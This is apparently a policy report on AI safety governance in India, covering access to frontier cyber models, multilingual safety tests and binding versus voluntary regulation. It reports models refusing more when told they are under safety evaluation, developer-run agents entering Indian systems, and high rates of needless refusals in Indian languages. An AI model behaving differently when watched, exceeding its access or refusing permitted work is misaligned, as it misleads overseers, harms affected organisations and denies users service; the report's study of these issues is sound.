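Velamakanni wanted to prevent catastrophic outcomes while keeping frontier models available to India and the Global South. For most uses these aims are compatible. A clinic in Nagpur that uses a public model to summarise medical notes, for example, does not increase the risk of an attack on a power grid. The aims can conflict when a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, but whether they do depends largely on who is denied access and why.

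Anthropic argues that restricted release gives defenders a head start, which they would have lost if everyone had received Mythos Preview at once. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If an electricity company repairs its software before then, an attacker with a similar model will find fewer ways in.

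The programme also benefits Indian companies outside it, because they run many of the same operating systems, browsers and databases as American companies and are protected by the same fixes once they install the updates. But a foreign partner is unlikely to check software used only in India, such as a state government's land records system or a cooperative bank's lending program, and Indian defenders need access to strong models mainly to protect this software.

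Krishnan argued for wider access on the grounds that Mythos had found weaknesses that people had missed, thought unimportant or considered too expensive to fix. Anthropic largely agreed about the need, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, access for fewer than ten Indian organisations is very little for a country of 1.4 billion people.

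Anthropic or a government could widen access without a public release by admitting more Indian defenders after checking why they want the model and how well they would protect it. This would serve both of Velamakanni's aims, although each new user would be another target for anyone trying to steal access. The October advisory weakens India's case for access, because a developer might hesitate to give a powerful model to organisations that cannot detect an intruder reading their files.

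The June order excluded trustworthy foreigners along with dangerous ones, and it did not cover American criminals. Customer restrictions also could not have prevented the break-ins that developers disclosed to CERT-In, because the agents involved were under the developers' own control when they reached Indian systems. Preventing such break-ins depends on controls inside the companies, such as those in the Accord.

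Velamakanni's two aims therefore conflict only if access means that anyone can use the strongest cyber models as soon as they exist. He did not say who should have access or how soon, so a framework based on his proposal would have to specify both.

### The argument for Indian-built models

India could also try to avoid depending on foreign permission. In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), the economist Nitin Desai argued that India needs a policy to avoid becoming dependent on others in a field dominated by the United States and China. He wanted the government to promote domestic models that are relatively free of control by their owners and the state, and thought India should not rely on computing power abroad. He was mostly concerned about political bias in what models write, but his argument applies at least as well to cyber defence, because a foreign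 government could not switch off an Indian model while a hospital network was using it to respond to an attack.

Capability is the main difficulty. Building a model at the frontier takes far more computing power than the IndiaAI Mission provides, and a model that lags well behind may miss flaws that an attacker's model can find. Most advanced AI processors also come from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government would keep some influence over an Indian developer's supply. Joshi seems right that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. Desai himself said the real test was whether Indians would use a sovereign model instead of the Chinese and American ones.

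Partial independence may still be worth having. If the weaknesses that agents exploit are mostly conventional, a second-best model could find many of them. CERT-In could keep such a model on its own computers, either an Indian one or a foreign open-weight model that nobody could withdraw. Its war room has already given it practice in working with substitutes. Criminals can download open-weight models too, so this argument supports keeping one in reserve much more than it supports publishing the strongest cyber models.

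### What a domestic framework could change

Lifting an American export order depends on diplomacy, and Anthropic decides whether to admit another Indian company to its programme. No Indian law could force either decision. India could improve its chances by having secure facilities and trained staff ready, since Anthropic will not give access to an organisation that fails its security requirements.

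A domestic framework could do more about reporting. CERT-In called the developers' disclosures "voluntary", which suggests it did not think the law required them. Parliament or MeitY could require any developer that sells its models in India to tell CERT-In, within a fixed number of hours, when one of its agents enters an Indian system. Foreign developers have already shown that they can provide this information, though they might object to the requirement. It would be one of the most useful ways to make the incident reporting Mandal demanded binding, because in these cases only the developer knew that anything had happened.

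Indian regulators could also prepare companies for a sudden loss of access. The August column in Business Standard treated frontier AI as an operational and geopolitical risk to institutions, and the June order showed how quickly companies can lose access to a model. Banks already keep backup data centres and practise switching to them. The RBI could ask them to do the same with AI, for example by running fraud detection for a day without its usual model, so that they find any problems before a real loss of access.

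## Testing AI safety in Indian languages

Language is a stronger reason for an India-specific framework than the risk of a bank suddenly losing its AI model, which is much the same problem in Mumbai as in London. Testing a model in English may not show how it behaves in Tamil, so Amit Khanna's demand for AI that works in vernacular languages is partly a demand about safety. Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support him. Many models behave worse in Indian languages, but the gap depends heavily on the model, and the mistake is often refusing a harmless question.

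### Why safety training carries over poorly

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Garg, Mitra and colleagues noted in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) that English often makes up more than 90 per cent of the data at both stages. The model therefore has to apply what it learned from English refusals to a request in Kannada. If it understands Kannada poorly, it may fail to recognise a harmful request and answer it, or mistake a harmless question for a harmful one.

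Safety filters, which are separate programs that check a model's input or output, can make the same mistake. The filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed little harmful text in Indian languages but wrongly blocked harmless text far more often than in the languages it handled well. A version about five times larger did only slightly better, so the developers attributed the problem to limited training data in those languages rather than model size.

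Many Indians also type Hindi or Tamil in Roman letters, with no standard spelling, and switch into English within a sentence, as in "mera account block ho gaya" ("my account has been blocked"). Most models tested in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) scored below 50 per cent at detecting toxic language in such text. Mixing languages may matter less for factual accuracy. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 gave answers without made-up content 86.4 per cent of the time in English, 24.2 per cent in Hindi and 24.4 per cent in mixed Hindi and English.

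Better language skills would not help with harms that nobody thought to test for. A widely used American test of social bias covers nine categories, including race, religion and gender, but not caste. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compared such gaps to the history of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for the people in the sample but did not reveal that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

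### Ten models in twelve languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. A team with regional expertise wrote the prompts in English, including 125 harmless ones, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Native speakers translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Each model answered all 6,000 translations, and another model, GPT-4o, judged the 60,000 answers.

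GPT-4o labelled 50.5 per cent of the answers safe, 18.7 per cent unsafe and 12.4 per cent ambiguous. The remaining 18.4 per cent were refusals. The share of unsafe answers varied widely by model, from 1 per cent for Grok-3 and just under 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 21 per cent for GPT-4o Mini and almost 50 per cent for Qwen 1.5, a small, old Chinese model.

The small models also refused harmless prompts most often. Mistral 7B refused 61.6 per cent of them in Punjabi and 30.4 per cent in Bengali, and Qwen 1.5 refused 33.6 per cent in Hindi. But Llama 4, which had one of the best safety records of the ten models, refused 23.2 per cent in Telugu. A Telugu speaker would probably see these refusals as a fault in the service rather than a safety measure.

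Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found that a model's answers received the same label in all twelve languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could produce a figure nearly this low. If a model gave its usual kind of answer 85 per cent of the time in each language, and its lapses were unrelated across languages, all twelve answers would match for about 14 per cent of prompts (0.85 to the power of 12). The figure is good evidence that models are inconsistent, but not that they are usually unsafe.

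The unsafe rates also need careful reading. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, was instructed to count factually wrong ones as unsafe, so a model that merely misunderstood Odia could add to the total. The researchers cut answers off at 200 tokens, the small pieces in which models read and write text. Indian scripts need more tokens for the same content, and GPT-4o called at least one Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. Bilingual reviewers checked 3,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The published rates cover only the twelve languages, so they do not show how much worse the models did than in English.

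### How an average can hide Tamil

Garg and colleagues did make that comparison. They used 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, along with versions of each in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Claude Opus translated the harmful ones, and native speakers checked a small sample. Four open-weight models answered: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and Sarvam-M, which Sarvam built on a French model. Another Gemma model judged whether each answer was a refusal, with the language and the name of the answering model hidden from it.

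The table gives the results when the models had no hint that anyone was testing them. All figures are percentages, and the averages weight each model and language equally.

| Language | Harmful requests refused (four-model average) | Harmless requests refused (four-model average) | Harmful requests refused by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8 | 1.6 | 75.9 |
| Hindi | 78.9 | 4.3 | 78.9 |
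| Bengali | 76.3 | 5.9 | 78.4 |
| Tamil | 70.0 | 5.6 | 59.8 |
| Telugu | 74.9 | 9.0 | 64.3 |
| Kannada | 75.1 | 9.7 | 65.8 |
| Average of the five Indian languages | 75.0 | 6.9 | 69.4 |

On average, the models refused harmful requests almost as often in Indian languages as in English, but they refused harmless requests about four times as often in Indian languages. Someone who read only these averages might conclude that the main problem for Indians is inconvenience.

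The last column shows the flaw in that conclusion. If a regulator required a model to refuse at least 65 per cent of harmful requests in Indian languages, Qwen2.5-72B would pass, because its average across the five languages is (78.9 + 78.4 + 59.8 + 64.3 + 65.8) ÷ 5 = 69.4 per cent. But it would fail in Tamil (59.8 per cent) and, narrowly, in Telugu (64.3 per cent). Of the 199 harmful requests, it failed to refuse 48 in English and 80 in Tamil.

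Weighting the languages by their number of speakers would hide the problem even more, although it might seem fairer. With the mother-tongue figures from India's 2011 census, Hindi gets almost two-thirds of the weight and the average rises to 75.1 per cent, nearly the same as in English, even though the model would still have failed to refuse the same 80 requests in Tamil.

Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem. It refused 93 per cent of harmful requests in Kannada, against 71.9 per cent in English, but it also refused 14.5 per cent of harmless ones, against 1 per cent in English. It seems to have been more likely to refuse requests in Kannada in general, so a test that counted only unsafe answers would have given it a better score in Kannada even though it was less useful. Sarvam-M was the most consistent, refusing between 76.9 and 80.4 per cent of harmful requests in the five languages. This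 suggests that training on Indian languages helps, though one model is weak evidence.

The study's main finding is that the models refused more requests when the prompt stated that they were in a safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. Refusals of harmless requests in Indian languages also rose, from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent. If a model can detect that a government test is a test, the results may therefore make the model look safer than it is for users.

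The Telugu figures are the least certain. A native speaker disagreed with the judge on 68 of 320 Telugu labels. In every case, the judge had recorded a refusal but the speaker thought the model had complied. Most of these disagreements were on four prompts, but the models were probably less safe in Telugu than the table suggests.

### The joint test by national safety institutes

In early 2025, nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including one Indian language, Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. India did not take part, and Canada's institute handled Telugu.

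*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and in every language the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions.

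One model replied in English to more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts. Many answers mixed languages or had nothing to do with the question, and the reviewer often had to mark them harmless because they contained no harmful content. The reviewer thought the models should have answered most of the prompts by saying they did not understand the language, but they very rarely did.

The AI judge and the human reviewer disagreed on 15 per cent of Telugu answers, the highest rate after Japanese. In one case, the models refused an English request for help with a deepfake advertisement that used a spokesperson without permission, but one model answered the Telugu version with instructions and a short passage on ethics. The AI judge accepted the answer because of that passage. India could not rely on automatic judging alone if judges make such mistakes, but the human review was also weak, since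 one native speaker reviewed all the Telugu answers.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises by the network, the latest in July 2025. India took part in none of them.

### Newer models

The gap has narrowed a great deal in the best models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a repeat of an older multilingual safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 answers in ten languages. The repeat compared English and three other well-resourced languages with three poorly resourced ones, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were marginally safer in the poorly resourced languages. Gemini 3 Pro gave unsafe answers 2.8 points more often in those languages, Mistral Large 3 did so 8.8 points more often, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did so 17.4 points more often.

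Gaikwad tested the same small Llama model on 75 harmful prompts and got no unsafe answers in English, seven in Hindi and eight in Bengali. A filter model judged the answers and no native speaker checked them, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the larger study found the same pattern.

The claim that English safety training fails in Indian languages is weaker for leading American chatbots than it was two years ago. But Bengali was the only Indian language in that comparison, which averaged its results with those of two non-Indian languages. Safety in Odia or Santali could still be much worse. The claim remains strong for small open-weight models, which a startup or a state government might choose because they are cheap. People who use low-cost services in less widely spoken languages are probably the least protected.

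### Caste, religion and the limits of translation

Newer models have made less progress on caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models with questions about two people whose social groups are implied by cues but not named. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a fair model should answer that there is not enough information. A score of zero means no overall lean towards the stereotype, and higher scores mean a stronger lean. Open-weight models averaged 0.60 on caste, the highest score for any kind of bias tested. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

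The problem lies more in content than in language. In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured stereotypes about caste, religion and region in six open models, most of them small. Average scores varied little by language, from 1.30 in mixed Hindi and English to 1.46 in Bengali, with English at 1.40. An Indian who applies for a job in fluent English may face the same caste bias as one who applies in Marathi, so translating an American test into Marathi would help neither.

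Translated tests can also reflect the concerns of another country. Some of the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu. One was a question about whether a named pupil at a Japanese school was Ainu, a minority in Japan. An Indian author would more likely have asked about a pupil's caste. One of the models garbled the Japanese name and then refused to answer on privacy grounds, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a question about a real child in Hyderabad.

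The network's institutes concluded that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. Gaikwad cited a test built from questions by 155 African experts, which showed that English-centred tests overstated how safe models were in other languages. The evidence for India is less direct because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Garg and colleagues, and Gaikwad all started from English prompts. Their results cannot show how the same models would do on questions first written in Tamil or Odia. Running both kinds of test on the same models would be inexpensive and would settle an important part of the experts' argument.

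*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a way to write such questions. In the paper's Samiksha project, civil society groups and users in India helped decide what to test and how to score the answers, starting with healthcare chatbots. This takes longer than translation, but it draws on patients' knowledge of the questions they ask.

### Datasets and speech tools

India could build on existing work. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri have published their prompts, and Garg and colleagues have released all 47,880 of their judged answers. *IndiCASA* (2025), which Ravindran co-wrote, is a dataset for measuring bias about caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. With *IndicGuard* (2026), Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues released a safety filter and about 33,000 examples in each of ten Indian languages. They produced most of the text with Google Translate, so it has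 wide coverage but may not sound like what people really write.

MeitY has issued a test suite, *Inspect India Evals* (2026), built on software from the British AI Security Institute. It tests models' knowledge in English and fifteen Indian languages, and their bias on grounds such as caste and region. It also tests whether they help with fraud involving UPI or Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. A model can fail the fraud test either by explaining how to forge an identity document or by refusing to explain how to enrol in Aadhaar.

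MeitY's first results are based on too few prompts to be reliable. All five models refused every harmful prompt in the multilingual safety test, but each model faced only five prompts. A model that failed 45 per cent of the time would still refuse all five about once in twenty tests. The suite's overall score also averages different abilities, so DeepSeek-R1 14B came third of five with 65.2 per cent despite handling only one of the five questions on digital public services correctly. MeitY called the numbers indicative and recommended at least 50 samples per task.

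Speech is the larger gap, because Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Garg and colleagues and the safety institutes all tested written text, while many people who read little will use AI by talking to it. In a typical voice agent, one program turns speech into text before the language model receives it, so an error in transcribing a Bhojpuri accent can change the question. Bhashini, the government's language platform, covers all 22 constitutional languages. IndicVoices, published by the research group AI4Bharat in 2024, contains more than 7,000 hours of speech from over 16,000 people in the same languages. Testers could use such recordings to check which accents a system transcribes poorly, and could record volunteers reading safety prompts aloud.

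### What a rule would have to require

A rule could require tests in all 22 constitutional languages, but even the *IndicSafe* prompts leave out ten of them, including Assamese, Maithili and Santali. Requiring tests only in the languages that a developer officially supports would be a mistake. None of the large models that Canada's reviewer looked at officially listed Telugu, yet they answered in it, and developers could avoid the duty by shortening their lists. MeitY could instead require tests in any language in which a service is advertised or has a substantial number of Indian users. In other languages, the service could warn users that nobody has checked its safety in that language. Tests should include Roman script and sentences that mix languages, because many people type that way.

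Any threshold should apply to each language separately and limit both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Requiring a model only to match its English results would not be enough, since Gemma 3 exceeded its English refusal rate in Kannada partly by refusing too much. The number of prompts also matters. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 prompts in a language, a regulator can be fairly confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below 1 per cent. The prompts should resemble ordinary use, so that the model has no obvious sign that it is being tested. Native speakers should check a sample of the judge's labels. Testers would also need to keep some prompts secret, because developers can train their models on published ones.

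The cost looks manageable for a developer with millions of Indian users. Five hundred prompts in each of 22 languages would produce 11,000 answers per model, which native speakers could read in about 370 hours at two minutes each. The developer is also the only party that can retrain the model if it fails the tests. If the developer runs these tests, a bank or hospital would pay only to test its own application, such as whether its chatbot states loan terms correctly in Odia.

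Public money would still have to cover the shared prompts, the speech recordings and testing in languages with too few customers to interest a company. Gaikwad argued for making this kind of evaluation a recurring budget item, which seems right because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could keep the secret prompts and pay the reviewers, so that a developer does not choose who marks its model's answers.

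## Voluntary promises or binding law: the argument and India's planned legislation

Indian law does not require developers to run safety tests in Odia. Nor does it require most of what the Indian experts asked for in October, including external audits. The experts agreed on much of what companies should do, but PTI reported that they differed on whether voluntary promises would be enough.

### The split among the experts

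Velamakanni called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient", according to Business Standard, and wanted binding rules on matters such as transparency and incident reporting. Khanna spoke of "an industry commitment", which companies could make among themselves or Parliament could give legal force. According to Rediff, many of the experts preferred a hybrid of voluntary and binding measures.

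Velamakanni has reason to use the word "necessary", because a company's own staff see a model months before any regulator does, and nobody can write a rule for every fault they might find. OpenAI's disclosure in September of six cases of unexpected behaviour depended on staff looking for such faults. But a developer that reports six faults gets worse headlines than one that reports none, even if the second looked less carefully. A binding duty to report would remove much of that disadvantage because every developer would face it.

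Companies that write their own promises can also keep them narrow. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves its signatories free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An Indian pledge drafted by Nasscom's members for themselves would have the same weakness.

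Opponents of a binding law mostly worry that it would become outdated. Debroy (2026) reported in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that experts at the February summit backed light-touch governance and more domestic capability. Business Standard's August column *Governing the AI elephant* (2026) described AI as changing too fast for rigid, specific rules to stay useful for long, and looked to papers from the RBI and SEBI for guardrails. The pace of change is a good argument against writing a particular test or model size into an act of Parliament, but a weak one against a duty to report break-ins, which would still make sense as models change.

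Srinivas Padmanabhuni and Chetan Mangalwedhe, whom Business Standard had interviewed in September, both wanted a mixture of voluntary standards and binding rules. Padmanabhuni would let companies follow voluntary standards for lower-risk applications, but place high-risk applications and frontier models under binding rules and a regulator able to delay a release. Mangalwedhe distinguished between models and their uses, and wanted binding rules for now only on uses such as credit and hiring.

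Mangalwedhe's and Padmanabhuni's plans would both impose binding rules on a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, but they differ on how to treat the model's developer. Under Mangalwedhe's plan, the bank would be legally responsible for the model, while the developer would owe the bank only what their contract required. TRAI's draft, as Hindustan Times reported it, would put telecoms operators in much the same position as the bank. Under Padmanabhuni's plan, a regulator could question the developer directly.

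Padmanabhuni thought industry bodies could usefully set common benchmarks and standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he told Business Standard that a body without a regulator's powers functions "more as a coordination forum than a governance mechanism". That description fits the Frontier Model Forum, through which the American companies now communicate with Trump's task force, fairly well.

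### What aviation and medicines regulators can measure

Velamakanni gave medicines and aviation as examples of industries where "strong, technically competent regulators" had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. Regulators have less they can measure in AI than in either of those industries.

The designers of an airliner must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion for each hour of flight. They cannot show this by test flights alone, because they would need about three billion hours without such a failure to be reasonably confident. Instead, engineers calculate the chance from roughly how often each part fails, and add backups until the chance of everything failing together is small enough. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in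 the same hour is one in 10 billion.

AI developers cannot do the same calculation, because none of a language model's billions of parameters has a failure rate of its own. A second model trained on similar text is also a poor backup, because it will probably make many of the same mistakes.

Developers therefore have to rely on testing, which finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a model gives 3,000 answers without an error, a regulator can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar requests. But if each of ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users in India sent ten requests a week, a fault that occurs once in a million requests would appear a thousand times a week.

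Medicines are a closer comparison. Doctors do not always know why a drug works, so regulators rely on randomised trials, which compare patients given the drug with patients given a placebo or an older treatment. Approval covers a stated use and dose, and the manufacturer must report side effects that appear later. A regulator could similarly test a diagnostic tool by comparing its readings of several thousand X-rays from Indian hospitals with those of experienced radiologists. Credit scoring is harder to test because nobody learns whether the applicants a bank rejected would have repaid their loans.

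A general-purpose model, however, has no single stated use. The same model may write poems, explain prescriptions and search for flaws in code. Its developer may also replace it every few months, whereas a pill keeps the same formula after approval. Unlike a pill, a model can also behave differently because it is being tested. The models that Garg and colleagues tested refused more requests when the prompt mentioned a safety evaluation.

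The comparison thus works better for particular uses of AI than for the models behind them, which favours Mangalwedhe's plan. But regulators can also act without exact measurements, by inspecting records, interviewing staff and stopping a product's use while they investigate. In March 2019, India's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash, long before investigators had finished their work. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a model if agents running on it kept entering other organisations' systems.

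India's experience with medicines also shows that a binding law can achieve little without competent enforcement. India has regulated medicines by law since 1940. In autumn 2025 more than 20 children died in Madhya Pradesh after taking a cough syrup. Government tests found the syrup was about 48 per cent diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent, against a limit of 0.1 per cent. A routine laboratory test can detect this chemical, and the manufacturer already had a legal duty to sell safe medicine. Testing a frontier model is far harder than testing cough syrup, so Velamakanni's condition that regulators be technically competent matters at least as much as whether the rules are binding.

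He was right that regulation has not stopped innovation in medicines, but it has slowed it, and a new drug often takes ten years or more to reach patients. AI models are replaced much sooner than drugs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by November. If an Indian regulator had taken six months to approve Fable 5, Indian customers would have received it after its successor was on sale elsewhere.

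### What a power to delay releases would achieve

Padmanabhuni's power to delay a release would protect people in India from some harms better than others. If a model gave dangerous medical advice in Bengali, a delay would keep Indian patches away from it until the developer fixed the fault. It would do little to stop a criminal in another country from using the same model to attack an Indian hospital. The hospital's security staff might even be worse off because they would have to defend it with an older model.

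The power to delay a model's release would probably work best if the law limited it to a few grounds and a short time. For example, a regulator might delay a release for a month because the developer refused to hand over test results. Most developers would rather share them than lose a month of sales in a country with so many users.

Stopping a model would be harder after release because companies come to depend on it. In December 2025 IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights after it failed to plan for new rules on pilots' rest. In response, the aviation regulator temporarily exempted the airline from some of the rules. A regulator that wanted to suspend a model used by half of India's banks would face similar pressure, so it should check as much as possible before release.

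### The European Union's AI Act

According to PTI, Velamakanni contrasted American self-policing with the EU's binding, risk-based rules and China's state-directed control. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties depend on what a system is for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Companies that supply AI for high-risk purposes, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, must assess the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The companies and public bodies that use these systems have fewer duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for most other applications.

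Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they made and tested each model and give certain information to companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

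The rules for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to start them in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In late 2026 the EU therefore binds the developers of frontier models but has yet to apply most of its rules on the uses that worry Mangalwedhe, who would regulate those uses before the developers.

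India could borrow several parts of the Act. The Act requires developers to inform companies that build on their models, and a similar rule would help the Indian bank that cannot find out what the developer's safety tests showed. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and Gopalan wanted similar coverage in an Indian framework.

One of the bans partly meets Khanna's demand. It forbids companies from using AI to exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in order to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This might cover a voice agent that pushes poor borrowers into ruinous loans. It would not clearly cover a wealthier borrower who does not know that the agent can confidently state a false interest rate. To meet Khanna's demand in full, India would have to add ignorance of AI to the list of vulnerabilities.

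The rest of the system would be hard to reproduce in India. The EU relies on detailed standards, specialist assessors and authorities in 27 countries, and still missed its own deadline. India would start with a small safety institute and few benchmarks of its own. If it copied the EU's whole list of high-risk uses, startups might have to prepare paperwork that officials didn't have time to review.

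A shorter list would be more realistic. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* proposed strict advance rules only for high-risk areas such as elections, biometric surveillance, and the allocation of credit or welfare. Companies in low-risk areas would face light regulation, and the government would prioritize transparency over content control. These examples omit hiring and insurance, which were on Mangalwedhe's list. Hiring probably belongs on even a short Indian list because of the harm done when employers reject applicants whose surnames signal caste.

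### China's state-directed rules

China has no general AI law. Its regulators have issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, in August 2023, generative AI services such as chatbots. Before offering the public a chatbot able to influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Hundreds of services have done so. The 2023 rules also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that calls for the overthrow of the state. They do not cover models that a company or university uses only internally.

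The technical standard for these assessments includes a test that India could adapt. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. This measures both dangerous answers and needless refusals, as tests in Indian languages need to. In Kannada, Gemma 3 27B refused 93 per cent of harmful requests and 14.5 per cent of harmless ones, so it would have failed on both counts if China's regulators had used the same prompts as Garg and colleagues.

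India would have to write its own questions, since many of the Chinese ones are meant to stop models from discussing politics. Requiring advance permission for chatbots would also be in tension with the constitutional right to free speech. An opinion article in ThePrint warned against treating greater state control as a virtue to emulate, and recommended technical standards because experts can revise them faster than a law.

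MeitY already tried a mild form of prior approval in March 2024, when it told AI companies to get the government's permission before releasing "unreliable" models, as Pattanaik (2026) recounts in *From Guidelines to Law*. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later after companies protested. "Unreliable" could have described every language model then on the market, so companies could not tell whether the advisory applied to them.

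China can also be strict with foreign chatbots because it has strong models of its own. India has fewer alternatives. If American developers refused to register, the government would have to either waive the requirement or cut off services that tens of millions of Indians use, and a cutoff would breach Velamakanni's condition on access.

### The techno-legal approach

The Indian government prefers a techno-legal approach, which builds legal duties into the technology. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said on 8 October that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law", according to Aryan (2026) in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*.

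UPI, India's instant payment network, already works like this. Its operator limits most payments between individuals to 100,000 rupees a day, and the software rejects anything larger, so nobody has to catch and punish the person who tried. A company could similarly block an AI agent from paying suppliers more than a fixed amount or erasing the record of its payments.

This works when a computer can check whether someone has followed the rule, for example by detecting that a payment is too large or that a video lacks a label. Regulators and courts would still have to decide questions that software cannot reliably answer, such as whether a lender's chatbot took advantage of a borrower or whether an employer had a good reason to reject somebody.

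The term also leaves open how much of the approach would be binding. Court Kutchehry's *India Charts Techno-Legal Path for AI Safety at Global Summit* describes a January 2026 government white paper that called for safeguards at every stage from development to use. According to the article, Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said that technology alone could not ensure safety and that binding legal obligations were also needed. On 8 October, Vaishnaw emphasised industry's role instead, saying it would have to take the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, as reported in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

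The two statements are compatible. Carmakers, for example, have the primary responsibility for making brakes that work, and the law holds them to it. But a company could also take Vaishnaw to mean that it may decide for itself which safeguards are enough. Rediff's summary of the October call made the term "techno-legal" even less clear by using it for a mix of voluntary and binding measures. Whether a measure is voluntary is a separate question, since a company can build in a spending limit because the law requires it or because it wants to.

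Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist on the prime minister's advisory council, made a related argument in June. He said that strict rules alone would not prevent AI's mistakes and that the people involved with AI would have to take responsibility, according to Punjabi Jagran (2026). He called AI an uncertain and complex system. In a 2024 paper for the council, he and two co-authors proposed manual overrides, clear liability and a specialist regulator, partly on the model of financial markets. Liability suits a technology nobody can fully predict, because the law does not have to list every possible mistake in advance. A law or a court must still decide who pays, so Sanyal's argument does not rule out legislation.

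### How the government changed its position

When MeitY published the Guidelines in November 2025, the government thought existing laws and regulators were enough. It repeated this on 19 December, telling the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

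Pressure for a law had grown by the summer. The Week (2026) reported that speakers at a legal summit in India in June called for a dedicated AI law and warned that existing laws might not deal adequately with accountability and privacy. Pavan Duggal, a lawyer, chaired the summit, which his firm helped organise. Technology lawyers would gain work from a new law, but MeitY's S. Krishnan soon made a similar case.

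In early July, Krishnan said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised, but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Pattanaik quotes him telling reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation".

Krishnan gave a fuller explanation later that month in an interview summarised in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would bind platforms without stifling innovation, and he expected the work to take time. India had exchanged notes on regulation with the EU and with members of Pax Silica. It did not intend to copy the EU's comprehensive law or the lighter approach the United States first took.

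He also cited the United States as evidence that thinking had changed, since the most vocal opponent of regulation was now controlling access to some frontier models. The example is awkward for India because Washington's June order blocked foreigners' access to two models without making the models any safer for Indians. But the order did show that even a government opposed to regulation will intervene when it thinks a model threatens national security.

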